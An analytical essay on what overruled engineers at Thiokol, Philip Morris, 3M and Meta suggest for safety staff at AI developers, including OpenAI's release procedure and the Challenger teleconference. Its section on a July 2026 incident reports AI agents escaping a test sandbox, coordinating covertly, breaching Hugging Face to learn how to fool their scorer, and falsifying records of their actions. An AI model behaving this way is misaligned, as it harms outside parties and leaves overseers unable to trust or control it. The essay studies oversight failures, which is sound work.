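# Lessons from overruled industrial engineers for safety staff at AI developers

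## Who the overruled engineers were and who AI safety staff are

Engineers and scientists inside a company are often the first to see that its product is dangerous, but they seldom have the power to stop it. In several well-documented cases, they warned their managers and the managers went ahead anyway. The best known is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Others come from tobacco laboratories, chemical makers and social-media companies.

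Safety staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a comparable group. Their job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of those models. The comparison raises the questions of which patterns from the older cases hold for AI safety staff and what changes when development moves much faster and the harm is harder to observe. These differences might weaken a warning, but they might also strengthen it in some respects.

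### Four industrial settings

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA. Its engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, Bob Ebeling and Brian Russell, knew that hot gas could burn past the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints. The night before the Challenger launch, they advised against flying in freezing weather, which stiffens the rubber. The Public's Radio recounted forty years later that four Thiokol executives backed the engineers at first and then, after NASA managers pushed back, approved the launch, in which seven astronauts died.

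At Philip Morris in the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele found that rats pressed a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug can be addictive. Management stopped them from publishing and closed the laboratory in 1984. Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at another tobacco company, Brown & Williamson. He objected to its use of coumarin, a pipe-tobacco flavouring linked to tumours in laboratory animals. The company fired him in 1993. When he later spoke out, it sued him and disputed his account.

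PFAS are synthetic fluorine compounds that barely break down in nature. 3M made one of them, PFOS, for stain repellents and firefighting foam. In the late 1990s, Kris Hansen, a 3M chemist, found PFOS in the blood of the general public, and Richard Purdy, a 3M environmental scientist, warned that it was building up in wildlife. Managers decided what to tell the Environmental Protection Agency and when. Purdy resigned in 1999 in a letter that accused them of delay, and he sent a copy to the agency. The following year, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS but maintained that it had no evidence of harm to people.

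Research teams at Facebook, now Meta, reported internally in 2019 and 2020 that many teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made it worse. Executives made decisions about the product, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the final say. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, made the findings public in 2021 by giving internal documents to the press and regulators. Meta replied that the coverage misrepresented research that had also found benefits for many teenagers.

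Few of these people had job titles that involved looking for danger. Thiokol's engineers worked on rocket joints, and Hansen was a chemist. AI developers, by contrast, hire safety staff to warn of danger, and have written down where those warnings go.

### How safety work is organised at an AI developer

OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail. Other developers have their own procedures, though OpenAI says its two main internal reports parallel those in the policy of its competitor Anthropic.

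The work begins with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One kind checks whether a model could help someone troubleshoot the laboratory steps in making a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a result crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in September 2026, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

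The framework covers only harms that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For Californian and European law, OpenAI uses a lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A safety researcher worried about a smaller harm has to use other channels.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several functions. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower and costlier work such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how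 much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model for use inside the company or by customers, and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", according to an appendix.

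The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. OpenAI announced it as an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, and under the framework the board can reverse a decision leadership has already made. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group concerned with OpenAI's corporate structure, writes only that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval. This power is hard to judge from its description because its value depends on whether anyone uses it against a chief executive who wants to go ahead with a release.

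Anyone at OpenAI, including employees outside this chain, can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. But the framework does not require the chief executive to answer a tester who disagrees. The closest provision is a commitment in the *Frontier Governance Framework* to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This should at least leave a record to compare with what the tester wrote.

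It is less clear who does the daily work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for each subject. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks, and outsiders can't easily tell whether having one head of safety makes up for that. Safety staff are in any case ordinary employees whom the company can move or dismiss, as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

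### What counts as being overruled

Someone overrules a specialist, in the strict sense, when they receive the specialist's stated objection, have the authority to act on it, and go ahead without meeting it. They can meet the objection by changing the plan so that it no longer applies, or by answering it with evidence on the point the specialist raised. Citing a deadline, a contract or their own seniority does neither. A specialist who kept a doubt private was not overruled on it, because nobody in authority could consider it.

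A specialist goes unheard when an objection never reaches anyone who could act on it, or arrives without the part that made it alarming. Some decision-makers can overrule a warning that others never hear. Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers, while four senior NASA launch officials later testified that they had known nothing of any objection. Being overruled and going unheard need different remedies. A better reporting channel would have helped at NASA, but it does nothing for a researcher whose memo the chief executive has already read.

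Specialists can also lose after a fair hearing. Suppose a tester argues that outsiders can too easily trick a model into giving dangerous help. Leadership pays for another round of test attacks, the safeguards hold, and leadership releases the model although the tester still disagrees. Leadership has outvoted this tester rather than overruled them. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, partly because the executive who wants the release often also judges whether the concern has been adequately answered.

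Judging whether a warning was sound takes separate evidence from how managers treated it. Managers can overrule a specialist who turns out to be mistaken, and a successful launch does not show that an objection was answered. Even the Thiokol engineers were partly wrong. Ebeling and a few others expected Challenger to explode at ignition, and there was some relief in the room when it cleared the tower.

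### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The clearest recent test of how warnings are passed on inside an AI developer came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions by themselves) can break into software. Some of the agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part from GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

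OpenAI let three outside assessors, two from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at the company reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how that scorer worked. It also found that agents had made small falsifications in the records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

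OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), puts more weight on agents searching online for solutions, though it also covers the preoccupation with the scorer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The check the agents were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

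METR has much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's staff, and the main account of what the staff knew, and when, is still the company's. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, excluded its own investigation and planned remedies, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it marked.

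On that account, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, as early as late May. Sabin reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, that responders traced it to the board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the board or the significance of the messages between agents.

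The agents set up a new board on July 8, and the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI first found evidence that the attackers were its own agents on July 20, and it said so publicly on July 21.

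If this account is right, nobody overruled a specialist. The people who needed the May observation in July had not heard about it. The June decision looks like a misjudgement by staff who had the alert, and OpenAI does not describe any colleague objecting. Emails that employees sent before the incident are relevant to whether the account is complete. The release procedure also largely did not apply, because the agents were still being tested. Whoever was on call made the important decision in June, without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or a decision by the chief executive.

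When OpenAI first disclosed its part in the attack, it promised to take its review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, citing the incident and the early results on Astra, and that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

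Thirty minutes is very short by the standards of the older cases. Thiokol's engineers first saw burned O-rings after a flight in 1981, more than four years before the Challenger accident. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face.

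## When an old case tells us something about a new one

People remember the argument on the eve of the Challenger launch because the engineers turned out to be right about the cold. If the shuttle had returned safely, hardly anyone outside Thiokol and NASA would know about the argument. Engineers also object to plenty of launches, drugs and bridges that then do no harm, and few people write books about those objections. Famous disasters are therefore poor evidence of how reliable warnings are, because they leave out the warnings that were not followed by harm.

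### What a record of disasters leaves out

Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions and goes ahead every time. Ten of the decisions do great harm. The safety staff are good but imperfect, and object to 8 of the harmful decisions and 99 of the harmless ones.

| | Great harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff objected | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Staff did not object | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

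Suppose staff raised 107 objections, and 8 of them correctly warned of a disaster. If there were 10 disasters in all, a historian who studies only the disasters will find that staff warned of 8 out of 10, and may wonder why nobody listened. But a manager who has to decide on a new objection before the outcome is known needs the share of all objections that were right, which is about 7.5%.

Staff objections are worth taking seriously even though only 7.5% of the decisions staff object to do great harm. When staff stay silent, the figure is about 0.2% (2 decisions in 893), so a decision they object to is roughly 33 times as likely to do great harm. Whether that justifies a delay depends on how severe the harm would be.

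We can't learn from disasters alone how often staff object to harmless decisions. If 10 of 1,000 decisions led to disaster, and staff objected to 80% of decisions, harmful and harmless alike, a historian would still find warnings before 8 of the 10 disasters. But a manager would learn nothing from an objection, because only 8 of the 800 decisions staff objected to would lead to disaster, the same 1% as for decisions in general.

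Choosing cases by their outcome can also hide a danger, as it did at NASA. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that, the night before the launch, managers had looked at temperature only for the flights with O-ring damage. Those flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included, because damage occurred on all 4 flights at 63°F or below but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

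### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand once you know it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested it on 76 Stanford students using a story that happens to include an engineer who is ignored.

In the story, a city has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 each winter to watch for ice and debris that could dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator is worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%. A city engineer warns of the hazard, but the chairman of the city's disaster commission dismisses the engineer as overzealous. Some students decided, before any flood, whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard almost identical evidence, but also learned that the city had refused to hire anyone and that a flood had followed.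 They decided whether the city was liable.

Six of the 25 students deciding in advance (24%) wanted the city to hire the operator. Among the 51 who knew about the flood, 29 (57%) thought the city should have hired one. The judge in the story warned roughly half of this second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes. The warning made no real difference, with 56% of those who heard it holding the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

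The students were deciding alone, and judging blame in a trial is a somewhat different task from setting a budget. Later experiments mostly agree, with complications. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of the actual outcome at 61% on average when answering with hindsight and 50% when told to answer as if they had none. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. None of this proves that the earlier judgement is the right one, and Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate how likely something is before it happens.

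Hindsight also leads people to judge dissenters unfairly. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, concluded that Thiokol's engineers had the evidence they needed but failed to show it clearly. *Representation and Misrepresentation* argues that this verdict was itself an ethical failure, because Tufte found fault without being sure of the facts. Comparing all 24 flights is a much more obvious step now that everyone knows temperature was what mattered.

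### Four conditions for carrying a pattern over

One well-documented old case can show how something happens, even if it can't show how often. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes a method of comparing similar events in very different settings. She suggests, for instance, that a theory of dissent could draw on corporate whistle-blowers, prison informers and victims of domestic violence. She explains each case on its own terms first, because it may turn out to be an example of something else. When she then compares the cases, she gives the differences as much attention as the similarities.

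For the industrial cases and AI developers, four conditions make a reasonable test:

- The mechanism is the same. The steps that led from a warning to a harm in the old case can also happen in the new one.
- The incentives are similar, so that the people deciding stand to gain and lose much the same things by going ahead.
- The harm is about as easy to observe, both for the dissenter who has to demonstrate it and for anyone who checks afterwards.
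- The dissenter has comparable options, such as people to tell, protection from punishment, or the power to cause a delay.

A pattern can meet one condition and fail another. Thiokol and NASA got used to O-ring damage over several years, and an AI developer could get used to a troubling behaviour in its models in the same way, so the condition on mechanism is met. The condition on observability is less clearly met, because Thiokol could recover its boosters after a flight and measure the erosion in thousandths of an inch. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) think the pattern does carry over, but they concede that with AI it is often unclear whether a behaviour is an anomaly at all.

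The comparison with 3M has a different weak point. Like 3M's managers, an AI developer's managers may have both the means and the commercial reasons to control what outsiders hear. But Richard Purdy could turn to an agency that already regulated chemicals, while a researcher at an AI developer would first have to find someone with comparable power over the product.

A difference between the old case and the new one can also help the dissenter. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages that outside assessors could read, while a burned O-ring provides no comparable record.

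Caution is especially sensible when comparing incentives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses tobacco and oil companies to argue for more openness from AI developers. It expressly declines to claim that AI companies share those industries' motives, and it notes that many AI companies have called for transparency. The tobacco case can show what happens when a company controls research on its own product, but it isn't evidence that any AI developer wants to mislead the public.

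### Two explanations of Challenger

To check whether a new case has the same mechanism as an old one, we need to know what the old mechanism was. For Challenger, that is still in dispute.

One explanation is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and deliberately traded safety for schedule. The Presidential Commission found plenty of evidence for this. In a January 1979 memo, NASA engineers called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable," and investigators never found a reply. From December 1982, NASA classed the joint as a part with no working back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In December 1985, Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a request to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the repair was far from finished. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

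Vaughan at first believed this explanation. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She chose the three most controversial alleged rule violations to study in depth. In the thirteenth month of her project, she found that NASA's rules had allowed all three. She then reviewed the booster decisions made between 1977 and 1985, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages, and concluded that the accident was a mistake and not misconduct.

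In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which people notice a departure from what they expected, find a reason to tolerate it, see no disaster follow, and come to regard it as normal. With the shuttle's O-rings, the amount of damage considered acceptable rose through ordinary engineering reviews, and each approval followed procedure. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches off one of them. NASA and Thiokol worked out how much a ring could lose and still seal the joint, at first 0.095 inches and then, after further tests, 0.125. At one point the worst erosion they predicted was 0.090 inches, about 5% below the first limit, and they kept flying.

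If managers took the risk deliberately, the lesson is to deter that choice with fines, prosecutions or dismissals. A dissenter would gain little by explaining the danger better to a manager who already understands it, and would need help from someone with power over that manager. On Vaughan's account, punishment does little to deter people who sincerely believe they are following the rules. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she wants regulators to look more closely at the setting in which people make decisions. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only 2. For a dissenter, her account suggests challenging the accepted limit early, because by the eve of a launch the organisation has approved it many times.

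Vaughan makes a strong case that NASA's managers followed the rules. She doesn't quite settle what they knew, since people can hide behind a procedure while following it, and documents seldom record whether they did. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her account. Foam had been striking the shuttle for years, and managers had come to accept it in what Vaughan calls a "gradual slide into disaster". It is hard to blame a few ruthless individuals when the same pattern recurs 17 years later. In *The Next Accident*, the space historian Andrew Chaikin takes a middle position, that schedule pressure "skewed decision makers' perceptions" of the damaged joints. This may be the most plausible reading, as it explains how a deadline could matter so much to managers who thought they were being careful.

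Even if a gradual change in what people regarded as normal explains Challenger, it may not explain the other cases. Philip Morris's treatment of its nicotine researchers looks much more like a choice.

### The argument that AI developers repeat the pattern

Barkett and colleagues make the most direct published case that AI developers are repeating NASA's mistakes. They study Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find the same four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They see all four at the leading AI developers, and conclude that a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

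The evidence for production pressure is fairly good. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers an index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research group, which found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments and gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

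But Barkett and colleagues go further and say that those who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014, 2016 and 2018, well before current products existed. Such works can explain why competition might shift the burden, but they can't show who carried it at any actual release decision. OpenAI's framework, at least on paper, requires safeguards before a High-risk model is released.

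False assurance is plausible but hard to check from outside. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, raised a version of it in December 2025 when discussing Johann Rehberger's essay on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Willison worried that nobody would care until an attack did conspicuous economic damage.

The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports this premise, because OpenAI let the testing continue after the early warning signs. OpenAI's later pause in training is only weak evidence against it, because NASA also stopped flying after it lost a shuttle. The June alert is the fairer comparison with an eroded O-ring. The public accounts don't establish whether the on-call staff had come to see such alerts as normal or misjudged this one.

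Structural secrecy means that the ordinary division of work keeps information from the people who need it. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left their companies and said in public that products came first. These researchers are a selected group, because people who are satisfied with how a company handled an objection have little reason to resign over it. Their complaint also suggests that leaders heard the warning, which makes it weak evidence of structural secrecy. The events of July are better evidence, because OpenAI says the leaders dealing with the outage did not know about the agents' message board.

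The premise about oversight needs rewording. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, an established regulator that had grown too trusting. AI has had no comparable regulator whose independence could erode, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call its governance "embryonic". The result may still be similar, because AI developers write and run the tests that are supposed to constrain them, but the remedy is different because someone has to create an overseer first.

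Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would not necessarily follow. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it more likely that AI developers have them too, but it also makes them a weak predictor of disaster, because most organisations in those industries never have one like Challenger. To learn how much these dynamics raise the risk, someone would have to study the organisations that had them and came to no harm.

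Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because the records were so full, and they say the cases show how the dynamics work, not how often they end in failure. They also acknowledge that the evidence from AI companies fits an organisation that is learning just as well as one that is drifting. They propose testing this by looking at what prompts a developer to revise its safety rules. Revisions should follow new safety findings if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. The index that Axios covered is evidence about the direction of the changes, but the test also requires their timing.

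*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay posted online in 2026, makes the narrower charge that Anthropic, short of time, used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing that same model, and then described this as a risk it was monitoring. The essay likens this to the acceptance of O-ring damage and presents the Apollo programme as the better example, because NASA stopped for 20 months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. But before the fire, Apollo also illustrated the fault. According to Chaikin, many people believed pure oxygen was safe in the cabin because the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used it without burning.

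### Warnings without precedent, and staff who disagree

Many AI warnings concern events that have never happened, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system, whereas Thiokol's engineers could point to burned O-rings. Bommasani and colleagues point out that precedent isn't essential, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. But that prediction rests on well-established physics, and they describe the science of AI evaluation as immature. They report that, for the less certain risks, some experts expect harm to society within months and others think it is decades away.

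Suppose the invented company's staff are as good as before, and object to 80% of harmful decisions and 10% of harmless ones. If only 1 decision in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of their objections will be right. If 100 in 1,000 are harmful, 47% will be. Two managers can therefore agree about how good the staff are and still disagree about whether to act on an objection, because they disagree about how common the danger is. For an event without precedent, there is no record to settle that disagreement. Some AI warnings no longer have this problem, because since July 2026 there has been a precedent for agents breaking out of a test and into another company's servers.

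Safety staff also disagree among themselves, which the example leaves out. Suppose 20 testers judge each decision independently, with the same error rates as before. At least one of them will object to about 88% of the harmless decisions. After almost any disaster, a journalist could then find a memo that predicted it. If a manager treated even one objection as a warning, the warning would be right about 1% of the time, which is about how often decisions are harmful anyway. The number of objectors would be far more informative, since around 2 of the 20 would object to a harmless decision and around 16 to a harmful one. Real colleagues share evidence and influence one another, which makes the count less reliable, but it is still more informative than knowing that at least one person objected.

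The engineers in the older cases disagreed too. In the late 1970s, NASA's engineers criticized the design of the joint and Thiokol defended it. In December 1985, when Russell gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, his colleague Bob Ebeling was telling the team working on the seals that Thiokol should not ship another motor until it had fixed the seals.

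## Making the objector prove danger

A company's default is what it normally does when it can't tell whether a plan is safe. If the default is to wait, the people who want to go ahead have to show that the plan is safe enough. If the default is to go ahead, the people who want to wait have to show that the plan is dangerous. A burden-of-proof reversal is a switch from the first default to the second, and it can happen without any change in the evidence.

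Ordinary hard questioning can look much like making the objector prove danger. A manager who asks an engineer for data, or points out a result that doesn't fit, is doing the job properly, and some objections ought to fail under such questions. But when the engineer has to answer "I don't know", a manager who is testing the argument keeps the plan on hold until someone finds out, while one who has shifted the burden of proof to the engineer treats that answer as a reason to go ahead.

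By default, NASA did not launch a shuttle until contractors had certified in writing that their parts were ready and managers at several levels had reviewed those certificates. Thiokol signed its certificate for Challenger's boosters on January 9, 1986, before anyone knew how cold launch day would be.

### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Bob Ebeling heard the forecast at about 2:30 in the afternoon and called together Thiokol's engineers in Utah. He then phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, who got him the forecast temperatures, a low of 22°F overnight and about 26°F at the planned launch time. McDonald asked for a recommended minimum temperature. He also told Ebeling to involve Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, because he wanted this to be an engineering decision and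 not a programme manager's.

After a first call with NASA at 5:45, Judson Lovingood, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions.

The main call began at 8:45, once Thiokol had faxed its charts. Roger Boisjoly explained that when a booster ignites, the joint flexes and the rubber ring has a fraction of a second to move into place and seal it. The engineers were fairly comfortable about the first 170 milliseconds, but much less so about the next 160. Cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it, so the ring moves more slowly. Boisjoly feared that this would delay sealing into the later period, when the back-up ring might not work either.

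Boisjoly's best evidence came from a flight in January 1985, the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F. Hot gas had got past the first ring and left jet-black grease around a 110-degree arc of one joint. Someone on the line objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the parts from both flights and the cold one was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and could say only that the forecast was "away from goodness". He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back.

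Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F. That was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Nobody had calculated that the seals would fail at 52°F, so the limit was easy to attack.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, what he recommended. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data did not change NASA's reason for flying since 1982, which was that at least one of the two rings would seal. By his own account, he also objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said it might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reading of the data but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

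At about 10:30, Thiokol still opposed launching. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol left the call for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnie Thompson, another engineer, went up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. Both stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Three executives were ready to approve the launch, but Lund was hesitating. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund gave way. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching, before or after the break. Mason and Lund remembered an unemotional discussion that came down to a judgement call.

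At around 11:00 Kilminster read out Thiokol's new recommendation, which was to launch. He said temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, who was in the room in Utah, told an NPR reporter that he still regrets not saying there was a dissenting view (The Public's Radio, 2026).

Kilminster's reason makes the reversal unusually easy to see, because the data had been just as inconclusive at nine o'clock, when Thiokol concluded that the launch should wait. During the break, someone had reminded the managers of tests in which a ring still sealed with a large piece cut out of it, but nobody had new evidence about cold. Lund told the commission that it took him several days to realise that, although Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

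The engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six joints of this type held. An engineer who had claimed that the cold would make all six fail would have been wrong about five of them, even though the flight killed the crew. Russell similarly says that the engineers were arguing that the cold greatly increased the risk, but found themselves having to show that the seals would fail, which "you just can't" do. He also concedes that the 75°F flight was real evidence against their case.

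Mulloy denied that he had put Thiokol under pressure. He testified that when a contractor brought him a conclusion, he would "probe the basis" for it to make sure it was sound. This defence deserves some credit, because the warm flight did need explaining and the 53°F limit was somewhat arbitrary. Mulloy also had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, although he conceded that the test device was not a real joint. McDonald testified that NASA would not accept the recommendation and that it asked for more data. Mulloy insisted that nobody told Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy had said in front of everyone that a firm no from Thiokol would be enough.

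Taken one at a time, most of NASA's questions look like probing. The burden of proof shifted mainly in Utah, when Thiokol's managers treated questions they couldn't answer as a reason to launch. But Lund said Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. Mason said the remarks made little difference to him, since managers are used to dealing with people.

While Thiokol was off the line, McDonald tried a different argument on Mulloy. As he understood it, the booster was qualified only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F, so launching at a temperature in the twenties was outside the approved range, whatever anyone could prove about the rings. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was at 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much propellant would barely cool even in a few hours at 100 below zero. He could see why NASA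 questioned 53°F, but not how it could accept anything under 40°F. He lost this argument too, but it was probably the best one available that night, because he only had to show that the launch fell outside an existing standard, without predicting a failure.

### What the data could support

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later tried to quantify Boisjoly's concern. Their *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) applied logistic regression to the records of 23 flights before the accident to estimate the probability of ring damage at each temperature. It found strong evidence that damage was more likely in the cold. They estimated that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature, and would have been at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

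Boisjoly could hardly have produced these figures in an evening. The estimate also extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, where there were no observations to check it against, and another reasonable model might give a rather different number. But the calculation suggests that the evidence could support a claim that something like one launch in eight under these conditions would end in disaster. That is much closer to what the engineers were trying to say than "the seals will fail", which the evidence could not support because even at 31°F the seals were more likely to hold than fail.

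### When a delay is worth its cost

Whether a risk of one in eight justifies waiting depends on what the wait costs. Suppose the probability of disaster is p₁ if the launch goes ahead now and p₂ if it waits, the loss in a disaster is L, and the delay costs C. Launching now has an expected loss of p₁ × L. Waiting has an expected loss of p₂ × L, plus the certain cost C. Waiting is therefore better when p₁ × L is greater than p₂ × L + C, or, after rearranging, when

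(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

In words, delay if the reduction in risk times the loss exceeds the cost of delay.

For Challenger, waiting would have reduced the estimated risk by 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.11, though this is only approximate because both estimates are minimums. Waiting was therefore worthwhile if it cost less than about 11% of the loss from a disaster. Thiokol's contract set a $10 million penalty for a delay caused by the boosters. If that had been the whole cost, waiting would have made sense for any loss above about $91 million. The shuttle alone was worth far more than that, and seven people also died.

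Mulloy was thinking of 53°F as a permanent minimum for launches, which could disrupt the schedule every winter. That was a fair objection to a permanent rule, but the decision that night concerned a single launch. NASA could have waited for a warmer day and argued about the rule afterwards.

This calculation doesn't require proof of danger. A delay can be well worth it even if the disaster it might prevent is unlikely. Uncertainty about the probability isn't a reason to go ahead either. Someone who finds risks of 3% and 23% equally plausible should use the average, 13%.

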